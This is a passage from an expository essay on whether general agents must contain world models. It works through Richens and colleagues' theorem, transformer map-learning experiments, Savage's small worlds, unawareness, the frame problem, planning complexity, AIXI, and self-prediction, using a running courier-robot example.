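The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The paper makes no assumption about how the policy works inside. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and a goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

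Two numbers, *n* and δ, describe the agent's competence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72% of the time.

The proof is a procedure for extracting a transition probability from such an agent by watching what it does. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability *p* that the courier gets across when it tries the bridge. (Each attempt has the same chance of success, and the robot can always return to the fork.)

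1. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can beep, then try the bridge N times and get across *at most* k times. Or it can flash its lights, then try the bridge N times and get across *more than* k times.
2. The robot's first action shows which alternative it has chosen.
3. The observer repeats this for every k from 0 to N. When k is low, "more than k" is the better bet. When k is high, "at most k" is better.
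4. The observer notes the value of k at which the robot switches from flashing to beeping, and divides it by N. The result is an estimate of *p*.

With ten attempts and a true probability of 0.8, the chance of at most seven crossings is 0.32 and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore flashes when k is 7 and beeps when k is 8, which gives an estimate of 0.8. An agent with a δ of 0.5 may still bet on more than eight crossings when k is 8, because the chance of that is 0.38, which is over half of 0.62. It would then switch at 9, and the estimate would be 0.9.

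Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each attempt adds two subgoals, one for trying the bridge and one for the result, and the beep or flash adds one more. A goal with N attempts so has depth n = 2N + 1, and the bound becomes √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ). For a perfect agent, the switch comes at the median number of crossings. This is always within 1 of Np, so the error is at most 1/N. With a true probability of 0.8, the largest possible errors are as follows.

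| Attempts (N) | Goal depth (n) | Perfect agent | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.025 |

The courier should take the bridge if the probability is above two thirds, and the true value is 0.13 higher than that. For an agent with a δ of 0.2, goals with ten attempts do not guarantee an estimate above two thirds, but goals with a hundred do. Longer goals can also compensate for a high failure rate. An agent that may do only a quarter as well as the best possible one still encodes the probability to within 0.025 if it meets that standard on goals with a thousand attempts.

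The bound is less informative for rare events. Suppose the bridge has a one in a thousand chance of collapsing on each attempt. With a δ of 0.2 and a hundred attempts, the bound on the error is about 0.0035, more than three times that probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that the bridge ever collapses, which matters if a collapse would be a disaster.

The procedure was tested in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

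### Why immediate goals are different

Richens and colleagues also prove that no such procedure exists for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. If the bridge gets the courier across with probability 0.8 and a ford with probability 0.6, the courier tries the bridge, as it would if the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.1. An observer can learn from its choices that the bridge is more likely to work, but cannot narrow down the bridge's probability at all. The observer can learn more from longer goals because the agent has to compare a count of successes with a number that the observer can adjust.

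Brooks's view therefore still holds for agents that only react. Two examples are a courier with a fixed instruction and a selfish player in a single round of the public-goods game, who can ignore everyone else.

### What it means to contain a model

The theorem shows that the policy holds the information needed to simulate the environment. It does not show that the agent uses this information to plan, as the paper acknowledges, or that any component of the agent looks like a map. A table with the right action for every goal and every history would also contain a world model in this sense. The result is compatible with much of what Brooks built, but it implies that an agent cannot become general without learning how its environment works.

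Savage had already shown that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences acts *as if* it had probabilities and utilities, but those probabilities could be wrong. Richens and colleagues recover the true probabilities because they assume that the agent succeeds, rather than that its preferences are coherent. If an agent does well only when judged by its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. For example, a courier that wrongly puts the chance of an open bridge at 0.5 would switch from flashing to beeping at five crossings out of ten.

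The proof uses goals that nobody would give a robot, such as trying to cross a bridge ten times and succeeding at most seven times. Such goals test knowledge of probabilities, so it isn't surprising that an agent that handles all of them has learned the probabilities. The theorem's importance for useful robots depends on whether ordinary tasks also require this knowledge. Some do, since the maintenance robot has to weigh its chance of completing the repair against its chance of finding an engineer.

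Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, reaches the same conclusion from simpler goals. The courier might have to choose between trying to find the bridge open on seven visits in a row and trying to find it closed on a single visit. The chances of success are 0.21 and 0.20, so a perfect agent chooses the streak. If the streak is eight visits, its chance drops to 0.17 and the agent chooses the single visit. Those two choices alone imply that the probability of an open bridge is between 0.797 and 0.812.

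Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, if δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as the best agent, even though its choices would reveal nothing.

Cifuentes's extension to agents that cannot see the state is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It works because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make every attempt the goal requires, so its only real decision is which alternative to bet on at the start. Cifuentes notes that the result may fail if slow successes count for less, and that it does fail in some environments if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. The extension may not apply to the courier at the fork, which cannot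 see the bridge and has to deliver its parcel on time.

### Good directions from a poor map

Experiments on transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, seem to show that an agent can perform well with a bad model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride was an origin, a destination and a list of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. Some networks trained on shortest paths, some on paths that were shortest after the street lengths were randomly varied, and some on random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

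However, a program can make legal moves at a high rate without representing the board. In one version of the game Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

Vafa and colleagues therefore used two stricter tests. The network should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection, and different continuations after routes that end at different intersections. The networks did much worse on these tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed street maps from the networks' output, the maps contained nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Forcing the networks to take detours also made their route-finding break down.

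Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute part of this. They examined the internal activity of networks trained on the same three kinds of ride, which lets them distinguish an inaccurate map from poor use of an accurate one. In the table below, the second column gives the share of intersections they could identify from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy, and the third gives the share of street connections they could read from that activity. For the fourth column, they sampled each turn from the network's predicted probabilities, and for the last they forced an unlikely turn about three quarters of the time.

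| Training rides | Intersections identified | Streets read correctly | Rides with no illegal turn | Rides completed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Varied shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The random-walk network has an accurate map, and its errors come from losing track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a ride and far from the destination, the pattern for the current intersection weakens, and the network may make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the correct pattern, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose to 97.3%, and the share completed despite detours rose to 71.9%. The test was also harder than the training, because training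 rides started 9 moves from their destination, while the test pairs were typically 32 moves apart. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test pairs for a similar reason, so that failures of long-range planning would not be mistaken for a faulty map.

The networks trained on shortest paths are better evidence that an agent can do well with a poor map. They do well on ordinary routes but almost never complete a ride with detours. They don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies only to agents that do well on *all* goals up to a certain depth. If anything, they fit its general lesson, since the network trained on random walks, which take it through a greater variety of situations, has the better map. Three networks are little evidence, though, and the one trained on plain shortest paths was also smaller than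 the other two.

A second study by Vafa and others, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), used planets instead of taxis. The researchers trained a transformer to predict planetary orbits accurately, then trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should need only a few such examples to predict other forces correctly, but this one got them wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that tries to explain the failure, says the network was similar in size to GPT-2, an early language model, and was trained on up to 20 billion tokens (the units into which a transformer's data is divided).

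Kepler described the planets' paths geometrically, without a law of force, and his description is enough to predict where a planet will be. A law of force is needed for other questions, such as how the path would change if another large body passed nearby. A network that only has to predict undisturbed orbits does not need that law.

### How accurate the model has to be

The theorem of Richens and colleagues bounds the error in the probabilities of an agent's world model. The bound shrinks as the agent handles longer goals and fails less often, but for any probability strictly between 0 and 1 it reaches zero only for infinitely long goals. Agents that face fewer kinds of task, or that are allowed to fail more often, can manage with cruder models. Sotnik's demand for a perfect representation is therefore too strong for any agent with a finite range of goals, although the theorem supports a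 weaker version of it for agents that must do many things well. The theorem gives only a minimum for what an agent must know. The agent may know more than can be inferred from its choices on these goals, and other goals could require more knowledge.

The theorem also takes the list of states as given. It concerns how accurately an agent must know the probabilities of moving between them, not how the agent could obtain or store such a list for a real city. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) takes the view that a model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose, but for an agent with many purposes, many properties are relevant. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which is difficult because real systems are open, complex and unpredictable,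 and data about them are limited.

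## Why no agent can represent its whole world

Someone has to list the possible states for a courier robot in a real city, and the robot then has to compute with that list quickly enough to deliver the parcel on time. Better sensors and faster processors remove some of the difficulties. Others are logical or mathematical and would remain for any robot, though they often rule out less than they first appear to.

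### Small worlds

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) based rational choice on a list of states of the world. Each state settles everything that bears on the choice, so an agent with the full list could decide in advance what to do in every eventuality. Savage summed up this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap" and contrasted it with "Cross that bridge when you come to it." He thought that people who followed the first proverb literally could not even plan a picnic.

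*Making decisions in large worlds* uses two proverbs to explain where Savage's theory applies. In a small world, an agent can always look before it leaps, but in a large world it cannot cross some bridges until it comes to them. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called applying his theory outside a small world "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous", although modern Bayesians treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances.

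Savage contrasted a small world with the grand world, which contains every distinction that could matter to the agent. A small world is a coarser description of the grand one, in which each state groups together many grand-world states and each outcome treats as fixed something that is still uncertain. The courier's small world has two states, bridge open and bridge closed. The state "open" covers both calm and windy days, and the outcome "10 minutes" covers whatever happens on the way across.

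Savage worried that the best choice in the small world might not be the best in the grand world. Suppose that on one bridge trip in twenty the wind blows the parcel into the river, and the robot loses another 100 minutes fetching a replacement. The average bridge trip then takes 16 + 0.05 × 100 = 21 minutes, longer than the tunnel's 20. The robot's choice of the bridge followed correctly from its own numbers, and it could not have found the mistake by calculating further with them.

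A small world gives the right answer if its probabilities are correct and each outcome has the average utility of the cases it groups together. Savage thought a small world was unlikely to mislead anyone by failing these conditions, but he could not find a practical test for it. Experience can often supply the averages. A courier robot that timed its trips would eventually learn that the bridge takes 21 minutes on average, without representing wind. This works for frequent hazards that do little harm each time, but not for a disaster that happens once or an option the robot never tries, such as the ferry.

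### Unawareness

A robot that has missed a possibility may not even be able to represent that it has missed something. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that the usual mathematical model of knowledge cannot represent an agent that is unaware of a possibility, meaning that the possibility has not occurred to the agent at all. Their example comes from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned his house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wanted. Someone who has never thought of the regulations doesn't even know that he is ignorant of them, as someone who wondered about them would.

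Economists had tried to model unawareness with agents who fail to draw conclusions from silence. In one example, a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at canine ones. On a quiet night, Sherlock Holmes infers that nobody came, while Watson doesn't make this inference and still considers every kind of intruder possible. Watson doesn't know that there was a human intruder, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it. But Dekel and colleagues found that, in this model, Watson is aware that he is unaware of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

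They therefore set three conditions that any model of unawareness should meet:

- An agent that is unaware of an event doesn't know that the event has happened, and doesn't know that it doesn't know.
- An agent never knows that it is unaware of a *particular* event, though it may know that there is something it has missed.
- An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

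In the standard model, an event is a set of states, and an agent knows an event if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. The proof starts from the assumption that the courier is unaware that there may be a ferry.

1. The courier is also unaware of being unaware of the ferry.
2. It therefore doesn't know that it doesn't know that it is unaware of the ferry.
3. But it never knows that it is unaware of the ferry, so the statement "the courier doesn't know that it is unaware of the ferry" is true in every state.
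4. The courier thus fails to know something that is true in every state.

In the standard model, the courier cannot have been unaware of the ferry, because agents know whatever is true in all the states they consider possible, and that includes whatever is true in every state. Dropping the assumption that agents know whatever is true in every state helps very little. Dekel and colleagues show that if agents still know whatever follows from each thing they know, an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing.

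Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same states to describe how things might be for both the modeller and the agent. The modeller's states all specify whether the ferry is running, but the states of a courier who is unaware of the ferry should not mention it. They suggest adding states in which some statements are neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a generalized model that allows several agents to be unaware of different things and satisfies all the conditions proposed by then.

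Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, reply that the theorem doesn't rule out the standard model. Some states in a model stand for situations the modeller wants to describe, and others are there only to specify what the agent knows. If the three conditions have to hold only in states of the first kind, a standard model with three states can contain an unaware agent. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) reviews several other replies that reject or restrict one or more of the conditions.

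However, Fritz and Lederman found a new argument for the same conclusion. Suppose that an agent aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B, and that an agent aware of "not A" is aware of A. In a standard model, "the bridge is open" holds in exactly the same states as "the bridge is open, and the ferry is either running or not", so they are the same event. A courier that is aware of the bridge is therefore aware of the ferry and, by the same reasoning, of everything else. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by distinguishing three kinds of unawareness: not attending to something, lacking the concept of it, and being unable to process it. They suggest that in two of these cases an agent can be aware of a combination without being aware of its parts.

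None of this proves that every agent is unaware of something. A chess program, for example, can list all its legal moves. The dispute is about how to describe an unaware agent. A designer with a suitable model can do this, but the description does little to help the agent. A courier can assign some probability to "something I haven't thought of", but to include it in an expected utility, the courier would also have to estimate numerically how good or bad that something would be.

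### The frame problem

An agent with a complete list still has to find the entries relevant to its choice. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a technical form of this problem in 1969. A robot that plans by logical deduction needs statements about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. When the courier crosses the bridge, its location changes, but the barrier stays red and the tunnel stays where it is. With 20 actions and 500 facts, the robot could need nearly 10,000 statements, almost all of them specifying that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians have since found compact rules under which a fact stays the same unless an action changes it.

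Philosophers borrowed the name "frame problem" for the wider problem of how an agent can work out what is relevant without going through everything it knows. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in his 1984 essay *Cognitive Wheels*. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but had not concluded that the bomb would come out with the battery. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot can tell relevant side effects from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, checking thousands of side effects to decide which to ignore.

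Dennett's story illustrates that checking everything for relevance is itself a large computation, but it doesn't show that every method has to check everything. The courier at the fork considers only three travel times and one probability because its designer decided beforehand that nothing else mattered. An agent that must decide for itself what matters, in situations nobody foresaw, has a much harder task, but no theorem rules out a solution, and people manage it well enough to get by.

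### Computing with the list

Now the courier has a correct list of everything that matters. It tracks the bridge and 30 other yes-or-no facts, such as whether a road is icy or a market is on. These 31 facts have 2³¹ possible combinations, or about 2.1 billion states.

To plan ahead, the robot needs the probability of moving from any state to any other, for each action. The table below compares a full list of these probabilities with a more compact format, in which each fact's next value depends on at most three present facts. Three yes-or-no facts have eight combinations, so this format stores at most eight probabilities for each fact.

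| Yes-or-no facts | States | Numbers per action, full list | Numbers per action, economical format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,048 | 4.2 million | 88 |
| 31 | 2.1 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 248 |
| 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 488 |

If the world is this orderly, a computer with modest memory can store an exact description of how it changes, but calculating with that description may take too long. A compact format for it is a kind of Bayesian network, which records how the probability of each fact depends on a few others. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities from such networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve thousands of difficult problems in scheduling, routing and design, none of which has a known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Paul Dagum and Michael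 Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating these probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard.

Planning becomes harder when the agent can't see the state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that an agent that can see the state can find its best policy in time that grows moderately with the number of states. If the agent can't see the state and has a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to be even harder than Cooper's. The agent has to consider what to do after every possible history. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 4 histories after one step and about 1.1 trillion after twenty.

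If there is no limit on the number of steps an agent can take, its planning problem can become unsolvable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always determine whether an agent that can't see the state has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability. A faster computer would not help, because the result holds for every program on every machine. A deadline would make the problem solvable, because a program could then in principle try all the plans. Discounting would also help if an approximate answer were good enough, because rewards in the distant future would count for almost nothing. The courier has a deadline, so its problem is solvable, but the computation might not finish before the parcel is due.

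One reply is that these results concern worst cases. They imply that no method is fast on *every* problem of a given type, but some methods could still be fast on most of the problems people actually have. If the courier's 30 extra facts have no influence on the river crossing, the courier can ignore them. If they influence one another only along branching chains that never rejoin, exact calculation takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network. The hard networks are those in which many facts affect one another by several routes.

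This is a good reply for a courier on a fixed round, because its designer can look for such structure. It is weaker for an agent that is supposed to represent its whole world, including the parts that lack such structure. Structure in the way the world changes also may not carry over to the agent's beliefs. Each fact may depend directly on only three others, but those depend on others in turn, and within a few steps a single observation can change the probabilities of all 31. Although the rules still fit into 248 numbers, an exact belief state may then need 2.1 billion probabilities again. Each further fact doubles that number, so doubling the robot's memory makes room for only one more.

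### AIXI, the universal ideal

What would be the best way to act for an agent with unlimited computing power and no advance knowledge of its world? Marcus Hutter proposed an answer in 2000 and called it AIXI. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its experience, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them all. If *m* is the last step of its life, its action at step *t* is

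aₜ = arg max[aₜ] Σ[oₜrₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ[q] 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters in square brackets show what each sum or maximum ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- *q* is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The program's weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves it.
- The sum over *q* includes only programs that fit. A universal computer U, which can run any program, has to produce exactly the observations o₁ to oₘ and the rewards r₁ to rₘ when it runs *q* with the actions a₁ to aₘ. Everything before step *t* has already happened, so programs that get the past wrong have dropped out.
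- rₜ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the end.
- The alternating sums and maxima look ahead. Each sum covers the observations and rewards that might come next, and each maximum picks the best action in response.
- "Arg max" means that AIXI takes the action for which the whole expression is largest.

Suppose the bridge has been open for seven days, and only two programs fit that history. A 10-bit program predicts that the bridge is always open, and a 13-bit program predicts that it is closed every eighth day. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. AIXI therefore puts the chance of an open bridge tomorrow at 8/9 and expects the bridge route to take 13.3 minutes. If it finds the bridge closed, it permanently rules out the 10-bit program.

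*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the general form of such an agent. The agent starts with a list of environments, gives each a prior weight above zero, and acts optimally in the weighted mixture. This is less than Sotnik's perfect representation, because the agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in. But the true environment has to be on the list, and AIXI ensures this by including every environment that a computer could simulate.

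No computer can run AIXI. To calculate the sum over *q*, it would have to identify all the programs that fit, and some programs run forever without finishing their output. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stop. A computer could keep running more programs for longer, adding the weight of each one that produced the right output, but it could never determine how much weight was still missing.

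Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only decision programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* computing steps before each action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. Among the programs it has proved never overestimate, AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate. It does at least as well as any agent within the same limits that can pass this test. But it has to run all the programs, so it needs far more computation than the agents it matches, about t × 2ˡ steps per action, on top of an initial search for proofs that also takes exponential time. If *l* is 1,000, enough for only 125 characters of text, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹.

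Programmers have built approximations that need less computation. One of them, which covers a much narrower class of environments, has had some success at simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

Even if AIXI could be computed, it would not be a neutral standard. A program's length depends on which universal computer runs it, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a bad choice of computer can lock AIXI into bad behaviour. They also showed that every policy passes one of the main tests used to call AIXI optimal, which is that no other policy does at least as well in all computable environments and better in some.

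AIXI cannot be computed, even in principle, but this result applies to an agent that has to be ready for every computable world. A robot that has to cross a river can ignore most of those worlds.

### An agent smaller than its world

AIXI acts on and observes its world from outside, and its formula does not include the machine that computes it. A courier robot is part of its world and much smaller than it. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) quotes. They wrote that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". It can neither perceive the full state of the world nor represent the value or the best action for every state. A summary by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, of an earlier talk by Javed adds that infinite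 data would not change this. The agent would lack the capacity to store what it could learn from the data.

The hypothesis covers many problems, but not all. The best policy for the courier at the fork, for example, is a single instruction. By contrast, *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* describes real economies as good examples of big worlds.

Larger computers will close the gap only if agents grow faster than their worlds. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves a version of this for a decision-maker with limited memory. If its memory grows faster than the complexity of its world, the loss from imperfect decisions shrinks to zero. If its memory grows at the same rate or more slowly, the loss eventually rises, even though the memory is growing. This second result assumes that the probability is not concentrated in a tiny share of the possible states.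 Where nearly everything that happens falls within a few states, a small memory may be enough. An agent can't count on its world staying equally complex, because the faster processors that improve one courier robot also improve all the other robots on the road.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a theorem by building the agent from the same material as its environment. The environment can run any program and consists of identical small parts that respond only to their neighbours. One example is John Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of the eight cells around it. An agent is a finite patch of the environment that receives inputs, updates its own cells and produces outputs. A patch of *n* black-or-white cells has at most 2ⁿ internal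 states. Adding cells raises this limit, but there are always some patterns of behaviour that a finite patch cannot produce.

Lewandowski and colleagues go further and argue that such an agent should never stop learning, but this depends on the agent's goal. A courier that only has to cross one unchanging river can learn the best policy and stop. Lewandowski and colleagues instead give the agent the goal of "interactivity", which is high when its future behaviour is complex on its own but predictable from its past. By their working measure, an agent whose predictions stop changing scores zero. They tested whether networks that observed only their own actions could keep the score up. Deep linear networks could, and did better with more layers, while a deep network with nonlinear units collapsed. The researchers describe the link between interactivity and adaptability as speculative.

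A small agent can describe a large world well if the world is regular. In the Game of Life, a black cell stays black if two or three of its neighbours are black, a white cell turns black if exactly three are, and every other cell is white at the next step. These are the complete rules for a grid of any size, and an agent inside the grid could store them. If the physical world has equally compact laws, an agent could in principle store those too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with a more optimistic one, the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which learning systems tend to converge on the process that generates reality. If that is right, an agent trained in a good enough simulation could act in the real world without further training. An agent that can't compress the world's workings into its memory has to decide what to keep.

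The simple argument that a part can never describe the whole fails when the world has regularities. But to predict anything in the Game of Life, an agent needs to know which cells are black now, as well as the rules, and most arrangements of cells have no short description. Fewer than one in 500 arrangements of a 100 by 100 grid have a description at least 10 bits shorter than a list of all 10,000 colours.

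A world that began in a simple state is an exception, because its rules, its starting arrangement and the number of steps since then describe it completely, however complex it has become. But an agent would still have to work through the history to get the present colour of the cell next to it from this description.

Prediction takes a lot of computation even for an agent that can see the grid. The colour of a cell one step ahead depends on a block of 9 cells, two steps ahead on a block of 25, and a hundred steps ahead on a block of 40,401. An agent inside the grid also has to do its calculations using the grid's own steps. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to go through every step. If an agent is part of such a process, a cell will have changed by the time the agent has worked out its colour. Nobody has shown that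 rivers and cities are irreducible in this strict sense, but the idea explains how a world can be easy to describe and still impossible to predict in time.

Irreducible worlds also contain shortcuts. In the Game of Life, five black cells can form a "glider", which moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing is in its way, an agent can tell immediately that the glider will be 1,000 cells further along the diagonal after 4,000 steps. Wolfram calls such regularities "pockets of reducibility", and in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* he links them to concepts. The courier's figure of 20 minutes for the tunnel is a similar shortcut, because the robot can use it to predict its arrival time without working out the movements of every vehicle on the way.

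## Whether an agent can represent itself

So far the courier has decided as though its thinking took no time. Now suppose it reaches the fork while the bridge is open, and it knows the bridge will lift in five minutes and stay up all day. Its planner needs six minutes to run. If the planner ignores its own running time, it compares 10 minutes for the bridge with 20 for the tunnel and picks the bridge. By the time it finishes, the bridge is closed, and the trip takes 46 minutes in all. If the planner counts its own six minutes, it picks the tunnel, and the trip takes 26 minutes.

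The robot's speed of thought is an essential property of this situation, as its battery was earlier. The robot needs only this one number about itself. Sotnik's requirement could be misread to mean that the robot must represent every component of its own architecture, which would take far more information.

An agent may also have to represent itself because other agents try to predict it. If robot B picks its route by guessing where robot A will go, A has to consider what B expects it to do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives this as a main reason for agents to model themselves as part of their environment.

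### A map that contains itself

A simple argument seems to show that no agent can represent all of itself. The representation is part of the agent, so a complete one must include a representation of the representation, and so on without end. Around 1900 the philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated this regress with a perfect map of England laid out on English soil. The map would have to show itself, and that smaller map would have to show a still smaller one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own world, makes a similar point about size. It states that "An agent can't fit inside its own head," since a self-model in every detail would have to be as big as the whole agent.

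The regress arises for maps because a map uses a separate patch of paper for each thing it shows. A text can use the same words twice. Consider this instruction:

*Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:"*

Anyone who follows the instruction reproduces all of it, including the part in quotation marks. The quoted words supply both halves of the result, so they don't need to contain a further description of themselves. Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

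Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, extends the trick to any computation. If *f* is a computable procedure that takes a program's text and an input *x*, there is a program *e* such that

e(x) = f(e, x) for every x

On the right-hand side, *e* stands for the program's own text. A programmer can therefore write "get my complete source code, then do the following with it", and some program does that. Such a program might count its own instructions or search them for errors. The courier could use its source code to estimate how long its planner will take. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that the same technique yields two programs with access to each other's source code.

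The regress argument therefore fails for source code. A program can contain a complete description of how it learns, remembers and decides. However, the source code does not include the current contents of the robot's memory, and reading the code may not reveal what the robot will do.

### Measuring one's own state

A memory of 10 bits can be in 1,024 states. If the robot sets aside 4 of those bits to record the state of the whole memory, the record has only 16 possible values, so each value must represent 64 states on average. A code can shorten the description of some states, but it cannot give each of the 1,024 states its own record.

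Thomas Breuer proved a more general result in 1995 about observers who measure a system that contains them. He assumed that the observer is only part of the system, so at least two states of the whole system leave the observer in the same condition. He also assumed that what a reading implies about the system must be consistent with the condition of the observer who has that reading.

Two states of the courier robot could differ only in the temperature of a wheel, while the robot's record is the same in both. If the record implies that the wheel is cold, it is wrong in the state where the wheel is hot. If it allows for both temperatures, it does not identify the exact state. A thermometer could make the record depend on the wheel's temperature, but then some other pair of states would share a record. No measurement made from inside a system can distinguish all of that system's present states.

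Breuer's result holds however precise the instruments are, and whether or not the system's behaviour is random. But it applies only to measuring everything at once. The robot can still measure its battery, its speed or the temperature of any one wheel, and a technician with a larger computer could record the robot's entire state from outside.

### Predicting one's own choice

The courier could try to find out what it will choose by using its source code to run a copy of its planner. But if the planner always starts by running a complete copy of itself on the same problem, the copy starts by running another copy, and none of them ever reaches a decision.

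A program cannot simulate every step of its own run and then use the result before the run ends. Suppose the run lasts T steps. Simulating each step takes at least one step, and using the result takes at least one more, so the program would need at least T + 1 steps. It can instead simulate a shorter version of itself or find a shortcut. For example, a courier with a fixed instruction to take the tunnel can read the instruction and know where it will go.

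A second obstacle would remain even if computation took no time. Suppose an engineer has a program, the Predictor, that reads any robot's source code and reports whether the robot will take the bridge or the tunnel. Someone else then builds a contrary robot, which does the opposite of whatever the Predictor reports about it.

1. It obtains its own source code, as Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It runs the Predictor on that code.
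3. If the Predictor's answer is "bridge", it takes the tunnel. If the answer is "tunnel", it takes the bridge.

Any answer the Predictor gives about this robot is wrong, and if it runs forever, it gives no answer. The same construction works against every Predictor, so no program can correctly predict every agent that consults its prediction and does the opposite. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and Turing's proof about programs that never stop has the same form.

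The proof allows another program to predict the contrary robot perfectly by running the Predictor and reversing its answer, as long as the robot doesn't consult this second program. Demski and Garrabrant note that a predictor facing someone who always does the opposite of what it predicts is either inaccurate or doesn't reveal its prediction. They compare the problem to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

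A robot that always does what a forecast says has a different problem. Either "bridge" or "tunnel" would be a correct prediction, so whoever issues the forecast can control the robot by choosing between them.

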